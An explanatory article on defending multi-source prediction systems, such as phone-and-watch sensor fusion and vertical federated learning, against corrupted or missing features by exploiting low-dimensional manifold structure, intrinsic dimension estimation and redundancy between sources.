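# Recovering Corrupted or Missing Features with Low-Dimensional Manifold Assumptions in Adversarial Defence

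## What is being defended, and what does the assumption say?

Feature recovery is a defence for prediction systems that take their input from several places. A phone app may combine readings from the phone's sensors with those of a smartwatch, and a bank may combine its own records with those of a payment company. Each supplier is a source, and the party that combines the data and makes the prediction is the server. (Papers also call the sources agents, clients or parties, and the server a fusion center.) An attacker who controls a few sources can change the prediction by sending false numbers. The defence relies on overlap between sources. A person who is running usually moves both wrist and phone, so readings from an uncorrupted watch give some information about what a corrupted phone sensor should have sent. Researchers model this overlap by assuming that uncorrupted data lie on or near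 a low-dimensional manifold, which is a surface with few dimensions. *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used this assumption to build a defence with recovery guarantees for features that neural networks compute.

### One prediction, step by step

In the running example of Liu, Xie and colleagues, a server has to predict whether a person is sitting from phone and watch sensor readings. The data come from ExtraSensory, a public dataset that Vaizman, Ellis and Lanckriet (2016) collected from 60 people during their ordinary days and described in *Recognizing Detailed Human Context In-the-Wild from Smartphones and Smartwatches*. Once a minute an app recorded a 20-second window of readings, and the users reported what they were doing, which produced 308,320 labelled minutes. Liu, Xie and colleagues divided the sensors into ten sources: phone accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer, watch accelerometer,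 compass, location, audio, phone state (battery, wifi, ringing mode), environment (light, air pressure, humidity, temperature) and time of day.

The raw data differ by source. The phone accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes 40 times a second, giving about 2,400 numbers per window. The watch accelerometer takes 25 readings a second, giving about 1,500 numbers per window. The audio data consist of 13 coefficients describing the sound in each 46-millisecond frame, and the phone state is recorded once a minute.

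Source i then applies a local feature extractor fᵢ, often a neural network, which condenses its raw data xᵢ into a shorter list of numbers, hᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ). This list is the source's block. The source sends the block and keeps the raw data. The server lays the M blocks end to end to form the feature vector

h = [h₁; h₂; …; h_M],

and passes it to a classifier that returns "sitting" or "not sitting". Here M is 10.

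Combining sources helps because a single sensor can mislead. Vaizman and colleagues recorded some people running on a treadmill with the phone lying motionless beside them, and a classifier using only the phone's motion sensors sometimes confused running with lying down. Adding data from the watch reduced the confusion. The sources share information, which helps the defence, but an uncorrupted source can also point to the wrong answer, so a conflict between two sources does not prove an attack.

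### When the sources are organisations

The same architecture appears in vertical federated learning, where organisations that hold different features of the same cases train and use a joint model without pooling their raw data. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) distinguishes this vertical partition from a horizontal one, in which organisations hold the same features for different cases, as two hospitals with different patients might. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of WeBank, a bank in Shenzhen that builds risk models for its business customers together with an invoice agency. The bank and the agency hold different information about each customer.

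Horizontal training gives every participant a copy of the whole model, so each predicts alone. After vertical training, an organisation has only its own extractor and still needs blocks from the others for every new prediction. Raw data therefore follows the same path to a prediction as just described for the phone.

The main setting of *CoPur* differs from vertical federated learning in who controls the sources. The server's owner also owns all the sensors, can protect them during training, and worries about what happens to them afterwards. In vertical federated learning, the sources are separate companies, and one that is willing to cheat at prediction time would probably cheat during training too, as Liu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Their defence needs clean examples to learn what honest features look like, and a single owner can meet that requirement much more easily than a consortium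 can.

### Three threats at prediction time

Suppose the attacker controls a fraction α of the M sources. The first option is to send coordinated false blocks from all of them. The attacker chooses the numbers in these blocks to push the classifier towards a particular wrong label in a targeted attack, or towards any wrong label in an untargeted one. The numbers can be arbitrarily large, whereas the familiar attacks on image classifiers usually alter an image by amounts too small for a person to notice.

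The attacker can also stop sources from reporting, which leaves gaps in the feature vector. Gaps can occur without an attacker too. In ExtraSensory, watch accelerometer readings exist for 210,716 of the 308,320 minutes, and only 176,941 minutes, about 57%, have readings from all six of the sensors that Vaizman and colleagues analysed. A standard classifier for joined features cannot run on an incomplete vector. Valdeira, Wang and Chi (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference*, give an example in which three organisations each independently observe a given case with probability one half. All three blocks are then present for only 0.5³, or 12.5%, of cases.

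Finally, the attacker can silence some sources and falsify others, as long as the total is at most αM. With ten sources and α = 0.3, the attacker could silence one and falsify two. This combination is difficult to handle because the missing data might have helped expose the false data. The server can identify the missing blocks directly, but it has to infer which of the remaining blocks are false.

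### Why inspection and averaging fall short

The server cannot defend itself by inspecting the raw data, because it never receives them. Sensor networks send short blocks to reduce communication, and organisations keep their records on their own systems for privacy. The server can still reject a block whose values fall far outside the range seen in training. This stops the crudest attacks, but a careful attacker will stay inside that range.

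In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that scores card transactions with the help of a payment provider. The bank cannot tell whether the provider used the right customer data, ran the agreed model or computed the result properly. They built a tampering attack of this kind, which sharply reduced the accuracy of joint predictions in their tests. Their defence uses auditing rather than feature recovery. The audit recomputes a random selection of predictions with the help of protected hardware, which the provider must help set up.

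Averaging is the other natural idea, since it is how a server usually combines contributions in horizontal federated learning, where each participant sends an update to the same list of model parameters. But a plain average is fragile. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, notes that one corrupted institution can move it arbitrarily far. If five hospitals send 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 1,000 for one parameter, the mean is 201.6, while the median is 2.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging, gives about 2.03. The median and trimmed mean work because all five numbers are values for the same parameter.

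Blocks from different sources contain different quantities, so a median across them would be meaningless. The third number in the audio block is unrelated to the third number in the location block, and the blocks may not even have the same length.

Two methods partly solve this problem. Valdeira and colleagues train the extractors so that the server can average whichever blocks arrive. This handles missing blocks, but one false block with very large values would still distort the average. Vaizman and colleagues computed a separate probability for a label from each sensor and averaged the probabilities, which performed about as well as joining the features. This also limits the damage from a corrupted sensor, because one false probability among ten can move the average by at most 0.1. However, the server then gives the phone beside the treadmill the same weight as the watch on the runner's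 wrist, and it ignores relations between features from different sources. Feature recovery is meant to keep the joined vector and use those relations.

### The assumption

Let l be the honest feature vector, the one the server would receive if nobody interfered and nothing broke. The assumption is that honest vectors lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than l has entries, because a few underlying factors, such as posture, movement and place, shape many features at once.

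The simplest such surface is a linear subspace, a flat one that passes through the origin. For example, if three sources each send one number and the honest numbers are always in the ratio 1:2:3, every honest vector has the form (t, 2t, 3t). These vectors have three entries but only one degree of freedom, so they form a line in three-dimensional space.

A manifold may also be curved. If one source sends the cosine of a compass heading and another sends the sine, the uncorrupted pairs lie on a circle, a one-dimensional curve in the plane. Curvature can leave some ambiguity, since a cosine of 0.6 is compatible with a sine of either 0.8 or −0.8.

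For real features nobody has a formula for the manifold, so the server learns it from clean examples with an autoencoder. This is a network in two parts, an encoder E that compresses a vector into a short code and a decoder D that rebuilds the vector from the code. For the circle, E could return the angle and D could turn the angle back into a cosine and a sine. For the line, E(a, b, c) = (a + 2b + 3c)/14 recovers t, and D(t) = (t, 2t, 3t) rebuilds the vector. A vector on the manifold survives the round trip unchanged, which gives the assumption its exact form:

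l = D(E(l)).

A vector off the manifold comes back altered, and the reconstruction error measures by how much. The vector (2, 4, 6) has the code 2 and returns as (2, 4, 6), with no error. The vector (2, 4, 30) has the code 7.14 and returns as roughly (7.1, 14.3, 21.4). Its three entries have moved by about 5.1, 10.3 and 8.6, or 24 in total. A trained autoencoder is never perfect, so Liu, Xie and colleagues also work with a weaker version of the assumption, in which the error on honest vectors is at most some bound δ:

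Σᵢ ‖[D(E(l)) − l]ᵢ‖₂ ≤ δ.

The brackets select block i, the double bars give the ordinary length of the difference in that block, and the sum runs over all M blocks.

A second assumption is that the attacker's corruption is block-sparse, meaning it is zero in most blocks and can take any value in the rest. When all blocks arrive, the server receives h = l + e, where l is the honest vector and e is the corruption. In the small example, (2, 4, 30) is the honest vector (2, 4, 6) plus the corruption (0, 0, 24). If three of ten sources are false, seven blocks of e are zero. Noise spread over every entry would violate this assumption, even if it were faint.

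The server can attempt three tasks. Detecting means noticing that something is wrong, as when the server receives (2, 4, 30), which no value of t produces. Correcting means finding the false block and restoring its honest value. If at most one source is false, the honest vector must be (2, 4, 6), because it differs from the received vector in one block and every other point on the line differs in at least two. Filling in means supplying a block that the server knows is missing, as when it receives (2, ?, 6) and infers 4.

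These tasks need different amounts of redundancy, meaning the degree to which some blocks determine others. Suppose the third source is removed and the server receives 2 and 30 from the other two. The second number should be twice the first, so the server can detect the conflict, but it cannot determine whether the correct pair is (2, 4) or (15, 30). If the second number were missing instead, the server could use the 2 to fill in the 4.

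The example also shows why running the received vector through the autoencoder does not repair it well. This operation, called projection, replaces the vector with a point on the manifold without regard to which blocks may be false. It returned (7.1, 14.3, 21.4), which fits the ratio but is wrong in every entry because the one false number shifted the two correct ones. Liu, Xie and colleagues instead use purification, which searches for a vector near the manifold that differs from the received vector in as few blocks as possible.

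Low dimension does not by itself guarantee redundancy. If honest vectors in the example instead have the form (t, 2t, s), where s is unrelated to t, they still lie on a linear subspace, now a plane, and an autoencoder with a two-number code can rebuild them perfectly. But an attacker who controls the third source can send any number without moving the vector off the plane. This is on-manifold corruption, and its reconstruction error is zero. A small δ on clean data therefore shows that the server's autoencoder fits, but not whether each source's information is also present in other sources. Two accelerometers on the same person plausibly share a good deal of information, while a location reading and a battery level probably share much less.

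## Do features from correlated sources lie near a low-dimensional manifold?

Sources observing the same event respond to the same causes, which is the main reason to expect their joined feature vectors to fill only a small part of the available space. The argument is reasonable, but feature recovery also requires the sources to be redundant, which low dimension alone does not guarantee.

### Shared and private factors

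A factor model makes the argument precise. Let z be the list of factors that affect several sources, such as posture, speed and place. Let uᵢ be the list of factors that affect only source i, such as how loosely the watch sits on the wrist. Block i is then a function of both lists:

hᵢ = gᵢ(z, uᵢ).

The joined vector depends on z and on all the private lists together, so its number of degrees of freedom is at most

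dim(z) + dim(u₁) + … + dim(u_M).

The bound holds when the functions gᵢ are Lipschitz, meaning that there is a constant L such that moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most L × r. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a Lipschitz function cannot raise the dimension of its input data. Most standard network layers are Lipschitz, including linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation. A feature extractor built from these layers can therefore turn three factors into 500 features that still have at most three degrees of freedom.

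If measurement noise is counted, honest features could have as many dimensions as entries. Each of the roughly 2,400 numbers in a phone accelerometer window has its own small random error, and each error is, strictly speaking, a private factor. The claim that honest features lie *near* a manifold leaves these small errors out of the dimension count, so the bound δ on the reconstruction error has to cover them.

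Suppose that four sources send 60 features each, and that each block depends only on 10 private factors. The joined vector has 240 entries but only 40 degrees of freedom. An autoencoder with a 40-number code could in principle rebuild every honest vector exactly, so the manifold assumption holds with δ = 0. Yet the server cannot use any source to check another. If source 4 replaces its block with one it could have honestly sent on a different day, the new vector also lies on the manifold. If source 4 sends nothing, the other 180 features give no information about its 10 factors.

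In a second design, the four sources share 8 factors and each has 8 private ones, and all 16 factors behind a source can be recovered from its block. The joined vector again has 8 + 4 × 8 = 40 degrees of freedom.

| | Independent sources | Sources with common factors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared factors | 0 | 8 |
| Private factors per source | 10 | 8 |
| Dimension of one block | 10 | 16 |
| Dimension of the joined vector | 40 | 40 |
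| Sum of the four block dimensions | 40 | 64 |
| Factors of a silent source that the others reveal | 0 of 10 | 8 of 16 |

The joined dimension is the same in both designs, so the difference appears only in comparison with the dimensions of the separate blocks. With common factors, the block dimensions add up to 64, 24 more than the joined dimension, because the sum counts the 8 shared factors four times instead of once.

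Even in the design with common factors, half of each block cannot be determined from the other sources. Liu and colleagues note that a server cannot recover the original features when two valid vectors differ in only one block and the attacker corrupts that block. Private factors produce such pairs because changing only uᵢ changes only block i. An attacker can exploit this by sending false private factors. If every source instead sends the same block, the server can recover the features even when almost half the sources are corrupted. Real sensors fall between these two cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their setting has "no apparent redundancy across the agents", although they expect the sources to have some information in common.

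### How to measure dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe its points without much loss. The classical way to estimate it is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The list of these variances is called the spectrum. If honest vectors lie near a flat five-dimensional surface, the first five variances are large and the rest are close to zero, so counting the variances before the drop gives the dimension.

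This works for the vectors (t, 2t, 3t), which vary in one direction, but fails for the circle (cos t, sin t). Points on the circle vary equally in two directions, so the spectrum suggests two dimensions for a one-dimensional curve. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, point out that the linear dimension can be as large as the length of the vector when the factors behind the data are highly entangled.

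For curved surfaces, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN. It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the volume within radius r is proportional to rᵈ. If the density of points is constant nearby, the volume out to the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and second neighbours are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution. With μ = r₂/r₁, the ratio of the shell to the inner volume is

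(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ) / r₁ᵈ = μᵈ − 1.

The density cancels out of this ratio. The expected share of points whose distance ratio is at most μ is then

F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ,

and solving for the dimension gives

d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ.

To apply the formula, one computes μ for every point, sorts the values, plots −log(1 − F(μ)) against log μ, and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimate of d. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme values can make the fit unstable.

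*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a shortcut that needs only the median ratio, where F(μ) = 0.5 and the formula becomes d = log 2 / log μ. If five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.20, 1.41, 1.83 and 3.16, the median is 1.41 and the estimate is log 2 / log 1.41, or about 2.0. Another version, which Schulte and Rügamer derive by maximum likelihood, divides 1 by the average of log μ and gives 2.1 for the same points. Both estimates suggest a two-dimensional surface.

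The estimate becomes more sensitive to small errors as the dimension grows. The expected median ratio falls from 2 on a line to 1.41 on a plane, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.035 in twenty, because in high dimensions the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. A median of 1.040 instead of 1.035 lowers the estimate from about 20 to less than 18.

TwoNN can be very accurate on artificial data whose dimension is known. Facco and colleagues sampled 2,500 points from a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space and estimated its dimension as 2.01. Their estimate for a 14-dimensional cube was 14.09. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme points, the estimate was only 6.05 at first, then 22.16 after they discarded the largest ratios.

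They also showed that noise makes the estimated dimension depend on scale. They took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added faint noise in 20 further directions. With about 1,000 of the points, the neighbours were far enough apart for the noise not to matter, and the estimate was 2. With more points, the neighbours were closer together, the noise made up more of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. An estimate is therefore most credible when it stays roughly constant over a range of sample sizes. For feature recovery, δ sets the relevant scale, since variation much smaller than the tolerated reconstruction error makes little difference.

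### What measurements on images and network features show

Most published measurements are of images or the features that networks compute from them. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), ImageNet (larger photographs) and other datasets. It used a relative of TwoNN that considers each point's k nearest neighbours, with k between 3 and 20.

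In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each network's last hidden layer is a fair model of what a source sends, since the classifier makes its decision from the features in that layer. *Twins* (2026) adds an estimate for SigLIP, a network that computes features from images.

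| Data | Numbers per case | Estimated dimension | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 784 | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 13–26 | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet images | 150,528 | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues |
| Last hidden layer of 14 classifiers | 512–4,096 | 12–25 | Ansuini and colleagues |
| SigLIP image features | 768 | about 15 | *Twins* |

The estimates are far below the number of entries in every row. The surfaces also appear to be curved. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16, one of the 14 classifiers, TwoNN gave about 18 dimensions, but covering 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components, and the spectrum had no clear drop. Ansuini and colleagues also generated artificial data with the same variances and correlations but no other structure. TwoNN gave a much higher dimension for these data, and the estimate kept growing with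 sample size, while the estimate for the real features stayed stable. A server that modelled such features with a flat surface would therefore need many more dimensions, and the surface would include many vectors that no honest source would send.

Low dimension also makes the manifold easier to learn. Theory cited by Pope and colleagues implies that the number of examples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension but does not depend on the length of the vectors. Their own experiments tested a related task, telling two dog breeds apart in computer-generated pictures. Classifiers needed more examples as the intrinsic dimension of the pictures rose from 16 to 128, but enlarging the pictures made little difference. If the same holds for joined features, the server should need little extra clean data when a source adds many features but few new private factors.

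These dimension estimates seem accurate when the true dimension is small, but they can be far too low when it is large. Pope and colleagues tested their method on images from a generator that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. They fixed most of those numbers at zero, so the true dimension could not exceed the count of numbers left free. With 10 free numbers and pictures of one dog breed, the estimates settled around 10. With 64 free numbers they ranged from 20 to 32, depending on k, and with all 128 free they covered about the same range. The generator may explain some of this, since it might not make full use of every number. But the estimates were also low in a second test, which added 256-dimensional noise to CIFAR-10. The resulting dataset had at least 256 dimensions by construction, and the estimates were between 20 and 28.

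Different estimators also give different results. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues estimated 21 dimensions with their preferred method at k = 5, 11 with TwoNN, 7 with a method based on paths between neighbouring points, and 96 with one designed to correct for curvature and uneven density. TwoNN even gave a higher estimate for handwritten digits than for colour photographs. Ansuini and colleagues accordingly treat their estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

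Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection, that dimension estimators do not track the true dimension of a network's features, even with a constant bias. If each layer is Lipschitz, the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet many studies, including that of Ansuini and colleagues, found that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. In VGG and ResNet classifiers it climbed to between 100 and 120. In three language models, Schulte and Rügamer traced the early rise to a general spreading of the data. Distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so the ratios between them moved towards 1 and the estimate went up. The pattern closely resembled that of a different quantity, a measure of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

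Dimension estimates can depend heavily on the relative size of the variations in the data. Ansuini and colleagues added a different random brightness to each MNIST image, equal across all its pixels. This gave the data another way to vary, so the true dimension could not have fallen, but the estimate dropped from about 13 to about 3 because brightness now dominated the distances between images. The same could happen with joined features if one shared factor, such as whether the person is moving, has a much larger effect than everything else.

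The low estimates are therefore good evidence that variation is concentrated in relatively few directions or along a curved surface, but only weak evidence that a code of 15 or 20 numbers would lose no information. A server can test that more directly by training autoencoders with codes of different lengths and comparing their reconstruction errors on clean vectors not used in training.

### Measuring what the sources share

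All the measurements above treat a dataset as one undivided collection of numbers. They could come out equally low for the independent sources in the table of factor counts and for those with common factors. Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, measure something closer to what recovery needs. For two blocks X and Y that describe the same cases, they estimate the dimension of each block and of the two joined together. The shared part is

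I(X) + I(Y) − I(X, Y),

where I stands for the estimated intrinsic dimension. Dividing by the larger of I(X) and I(Y) gives a coefficient that should lie between 0 and 1. Two sources from the design with common factors have 16 dimensions each and 24 together, so they share 8, and the coefficient is 0.5. Two independent sources have 10 each and 20 together, which gives 0.

A cylinder shows why the division into blocks matters. Suppose that x and z trace a circle and that y, the position along the cylinder, is unrelated to both. The points then form a two-dimensional surface. If one source sends x and y while another sends z, the coefficient is (2 + 1 − 2)/2 = 0.5, because z largely determines x. If one source sends x and z while another sends y, it is (1 + 1 − 2)/1 = 0. The data and their joined dimension are the same in both cases, but the sources can be checked against each other only in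 the first.

The coefficient also detects relations that ordinary correlation misses. Basile and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral, so the two coordinates were closely but very nonlinearly related. The squared linear correlation was 0.01 and a common nonlinear measure gave 0.02, while their coefficient averaged 0.98. To test whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffle the rows of one block so that they no longer match the other block's, then compare the joined dimension before and after. They also report clear correlations between network features of images and of their accompanying texts, where existing methods found little. This is encouraging for one of the datasets used by Liu and colleagues, which has two sources of image features and two of text features, although these features differ from the ones Basile and colleagues tested.

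The method has the weaknesses of TwoNN and combines three uncertain estimates. If the true dimensions are 20, 20 and 30, the shared part is 10, but errors of up to 2 in each estimate could put the result anywhere from 4 to 16. The method also doesn't distinguish between a feature with one possible value and a feature with finitely many. For example, it treats the cosine and sine of a compass heading as fully related, with a coefficient of 1, although a server restoring a missing sine may still have two candidates.

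### Several surfaces, isolated points and graphs

The evidence is weaker for a single smooth manifold than for low dimension in general. Schulte and Rügamer summarise *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2023), which tested several common image datasets. Images of each class appeared to lie on their own connected surface, separate from those of other classes, and the estimated dimension varied between classes. Sensor data could plausibly have a similar shape, with sitting, driving and running each producing a cluster of feature vectors and few examples in between.

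This is more a problem for the autoencoder than for the idea of redundancy. A continuous decoder that accepts any code produces a connected set of outputs. If that set covers two separate clusters, it must also include a bridge of vectors between them that no honest set of sources produces. The server would still give those vectors a low reconstruction error. The code also has to be long enough for the most complicated cluster. If sitting needs 5 dimensions and running needs 20, the code needs at least 20, which gives the server more freedom than it needs when it rebuilds vectors for a person who is sitting.

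Language models raise a different difficulty because they represent text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign one vector to each token in a fixed vocabulary. Schulte and Rügamer observe that these vectors form a finite set of isolated points, which has dimension zero under the usual mathematical definitions. The set of features that later layers compute from texts of finite length also has dimension zero, because there are only countably many such texts. Schulte and Rügamer contrast this with images, where it makes sense for one picture to change gradually into another. They also mention that Robinson and colleagues (2025) raised other concerns about the manifold hypothesis for language-model embeddings.

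A set of isolated points has dimension zero, but that does not make the features redundant. The points can be scattered in all directions, and the vectors that different sources send can be unrelated. In the running example, the phone's wifi status and ringing mode are discrete, so they add nothing to the intrinsic dimension in the strict sense. But if no other sensor reveals the ringing mode, the server cannot check it. A count of continuous dimensions therefore misses discrete private factors.

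A third doubt arises when cases depend on one another. In *A Robust Detection and Correction Framework for GNN-based Vertical Federated Learning*, Yang, Fan and colleagues study predictions about the nodes of a graph, where a node's features also depend on those of its neighbours. They argue that the autoencoder in *CoPur* assumes that cases are independent, and that the links between nodes make it hard to learn a suitable feature subspace. They do not test this claim. Their main experiments compare their method with no defence and with a rule that removes the source farthest from the others, and they report no reconstruction errors for an autoencoder.

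The argument has some merit, because 1,000 closely linked nodes provide less independent evidence about the manifold than 1,000 unrelated ones. A neighbour's features may also add factors for the server to model. But dependence can also help. If several sources have information about the same neighbours, those neighbours become shared factors. Yang and colleagues themselves use the dependence between nodes to replace false blocks. Liu and colleagues train their autoencoder on phone recordings, in which successive minutes from one person are also dependent. Without a direct comparison, the difficulty with graphs remains a conjecture.

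### When honest data leave the learned manifold

The server's autoencoder learns the manifold from past examples, so honest vectors can later fall away from the learned surface. A user may buy a new phone or start carrying their phone in a bag, and a sensor's readings may drift slowly as it ages. Rare events, such as a fall, may also be missing from the training data.

One consequence is false alarms. Suppose the server raises an alarm whenever the reconstruction error exceeds the 99th percentile for honest training vectors. At one prediction a minute, it will raise about 14 false alarms a day even if nothing changes. If a new phone pushes 10% of honest vectors above the threshold, it will raise 144 a day. The server can raise the threshold or assume a larger δ, but either change leaves more room for false features.

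More seriously, the server may replace a correct reading, because it cannot distinguish a real change from an attack using the vector alone. In the earlier example, the three sources' honest numbers are in the ratio 1:2:3. If the third source really changes and sends 8 instead of 6, the server receives (2, 4, 8) and wrongly restores (2, 4, 6).

The server can even correct the wrong source. If the second and third sources drift upwards together by 25%, as two sensors in the same overheating phone might, the true values (2, 4, 6) arrive as (2, 5, 7.5). The consistent set of values that changes the fewest blocks is (2.5, 5, 7.5), which alters only the first source, so the server overwrites the one reading that was still accurate. Drift that affects several sources at once violates the assumption that errors are confined to a few blocks, even if each source is honest.

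The same danger arises without any fault when a runner on a treadmill leaves their phone beside the machine. The phone's accelerometer, gyroscope and other motion sensors detect no movement, and only the watch accelerometer does. If the training data contain few such cases, the vector that changes the fewest blocks may be one in which the watch is also still. Purification would then remove the best evidence that the person is running. Adding clean examples of such cases to the training data would reduce this risk by making this combination of readings part of the learned manifold.

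Yang and colleagues measure the harm that overwriting honest data can do, though their method uses no autoencoder. Their server first estimates how much each source contributes to correct predictions on a validation set, and always labels the source with the lowest contribution as malicious. At prediction time, it finds the stored training node whose blocks from the other sources are most similar to those just received, and replaces the suspected block with that node's corresponding block. If there is no attacker, the server therefore overwrites an honest source's features.

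The tests used three graph datasets, Cora, Cora ML and Pubmed, with a standard graph network as the feature extractor. The following accuracies were measured without an attack.

| Dataset and number of sources | All blocks kept | One honest block dropped | One honest block replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 80.10% | 54.10% | 70.93% |
| Cora, 4 | 79.00% | 68.53% | 73.33% |
| Cora ML, 2 | 84.90% | 56.59% | 78.09% |
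| Cora ML, 4 | 84.87% | 76.89% | 82.69% |
| Pubmed, 2 | 77.83% | 64.20% | 71.56% |
| Pubmed, 4 | 77.63% | 70.70% | 76.16% |

Replacing an honest block lowered the score by 1.5 to 9.2 percentage points. The loss was smaller with four sources than with two, presumably because each block then held a smaller part of the features. The figures also give a rough indication of how redundant the sources are. On Cora with two sources, dropping a block lowered the score by 26.0 points, and the replacement regained 16.8 of them, so the remaining source carried a good deal of useful information about the missing features. The other 9.2 points may reflect private factors, but a better recovery method might have regained some of them. Part of the loss from dropping a block may also occur because the classifier learned from complete vectors.

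An autoencoder can accurately reconstruct vectors far outside its training range. Suppose the server trains one on vectors (t, 2t, 3t) with t between 0 and 10, and it learns the exact linear formula. It will also reconstruct (100, 200, 300) with no error. This is useful if the relation still holds at that range, because the server does not reject an honest but extreme case. But if honest sources behave differently there, for instance because one sensor cannot report values above 50, the autoencoder will treat an impossible vector as normal and an honest one as corrupt. A nonlinear autoencoder's behaviour beyond the training data may be harder to predict. A low reconstruction error therefore shows that a vector fits the learned relations, but not necessarily that it resembles past honest data.

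The ExtraSensory test by Liu and colleagues leaves much of this unanswered. They trained on one user's first 1,721 examples and tested on that user's remaining 465. The later recordings may include some natural change in behaviour, but the test does not cover a different wearer, whose genuine movements the server could misclassify as corruption.

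## How does redundancy expose and correct false entries?

The mathematics is simplest when the manifold is a linear subspace. Every honest feature vector then has the form

l = Uz,

where z is a list of k factors and U is a fixed matrix with one row per feature and one column per factor. The rows of U divide into blocks in the same way as the features, so source i should send Uᵢz. The columns of U are linearly independent, which means that two different lists of factors never produce the same complete feature vector.

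Suppose five sources each send one number, and their honest readings are (1, 2, 1, 2, 1) times a shared factor t. Then U is the single column (1, 2, 1, 2, 1) and z is t. When t = 2, the honest vector is (2, 4, 2, 4, 2). The server knows U but not t, and has to work out t from whatever the sources send.

### Detecting a conflict

If the fifth source sends 12, the server receives (2, 4, 2, 4, 12). Honest readings always satisfy four equations: h₂ = 2h₁, h₃ = h₁, h₄ = 2h₁ and h₅ = h₁. The first three hold here, but the last is off by 10. In general, d features and k factors give d − k independent equations of this kind. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, who studied how to recover a list of numbers from a partly corrupted encoding, collect the equations in a matrix F with FU = 0. For a received vector h = Uz + e, this gives

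Fh = FUz + Fe = Fe.

The honest features cancel, so any nonzero result must come from the corruption e.

An equivalent test uses least squares, which finds the point of the subspace closest to h. The matrix P_U = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ performs this projection, and the difference between the received vector and its projection is the residual,

r = h − P_U h = (I − P_U)h.

In the example, UᵀU = 11 and Uᵀh = 32, so least squares gives t = 32/11, or about 2.91. The residual is roughly (−0.91, −1.82, −0.91, −1.82, 9.09). It isn't zero, so the server can detect that at least one reading is false.

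*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows when this test is reliable for control systems whose sensors an attacker may corrupt. If at most q blocks are false, a zero residual rules out corruption exactly when the columns of U stay linearly independent after the deletion of any q blocks. A zero residual puts h in the same subspace as the uncorrupted vector l, so their difference e equals Uv for some v. Since e is zero in all the uncorrupted blocks, the rows of U for those blocks multiply v to zero. The columns of U are still linearly independent when restricted to those rows, so v must be zero, and therefore e is zero too.

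In the five-source example, any one reading determines t, so the test detects up to four false sources. An attacker who controls all five can send (5, 10, 5, 10, 5) and leave no residual. When sources share less information, an attacker may need to control only a few of them, a problem known in power grids.

Real readings are noisy, so the residual is never exactly zero. Suppose every uncorrupted reading is within 0.1 of its true value. Lee and colleagues show that without an attack, no source's residual can exceed √5 × 0.1, or about 0.22, so a larger one proves that some reading is false. A false reading can still leave every residual below this threshold, but if at most one source is false, their bounds then imply that its reading is off by less than 0.82 and the estimate of t by less than 0.25.

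### Why projection spreads the error

As in the earlier three-source example, projection detects the attack but repairs it badly, returning about (2.91, 5.82, 2.91, 5.82, 2.91). Since the honest vector already lies in the subspace, P_U l = l, and

P_U h = P_U l + P_U e = l + P_U e.

The recovery error is therefore P_U e. If only source j is false, the error in block i is

Uᵢ(UᵀU)⁻¹Uⱼᵀeⱼ,

which is usually nonzero when the two sources share factors. Here e = (0, 0, 0, 0, 10) and P_U e = (10/11) × (1, 2, 1, 2, 1). Sources 2 and 4 are honest, yet their entries end up with twice the error of the fifth. The error also grows in proportion to the corruption. If the fifth source sends 1,002 instead of 12, the estimate of t rises to about 92.9.

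Projection behaves this way because it minimises the sum of squared errors. At t = 2, the fifth source has an error of 10, which contributes 100 to the sum. Moving t to 2.91 reduces that contribution to about 82.6 and adds only 8.3 for the other four sources. Least squares therefore reduces one large error by allowing several small ones.

Liu and colleagues use this weakness in an attack that needs no knowledge of the model or the other sources. The false source multiplies its honest block by a chosen negative number. If the fifth source uses −10, it sends −20 instead of 2. Then Uᵀh = 2 + 8 + 2 + 8 − 20 = 0, and projection returns a vector of zeros.

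Projection works well for faint noise spread evenly over all features. If the noise is independent and has the same variance in every feature, projection leaves on average only k/d of its squared length, which is one sixth for k = 40 factors and d = 240 features. But an attacker can concentrate the corruption in a few blocks and align it with the subspace.

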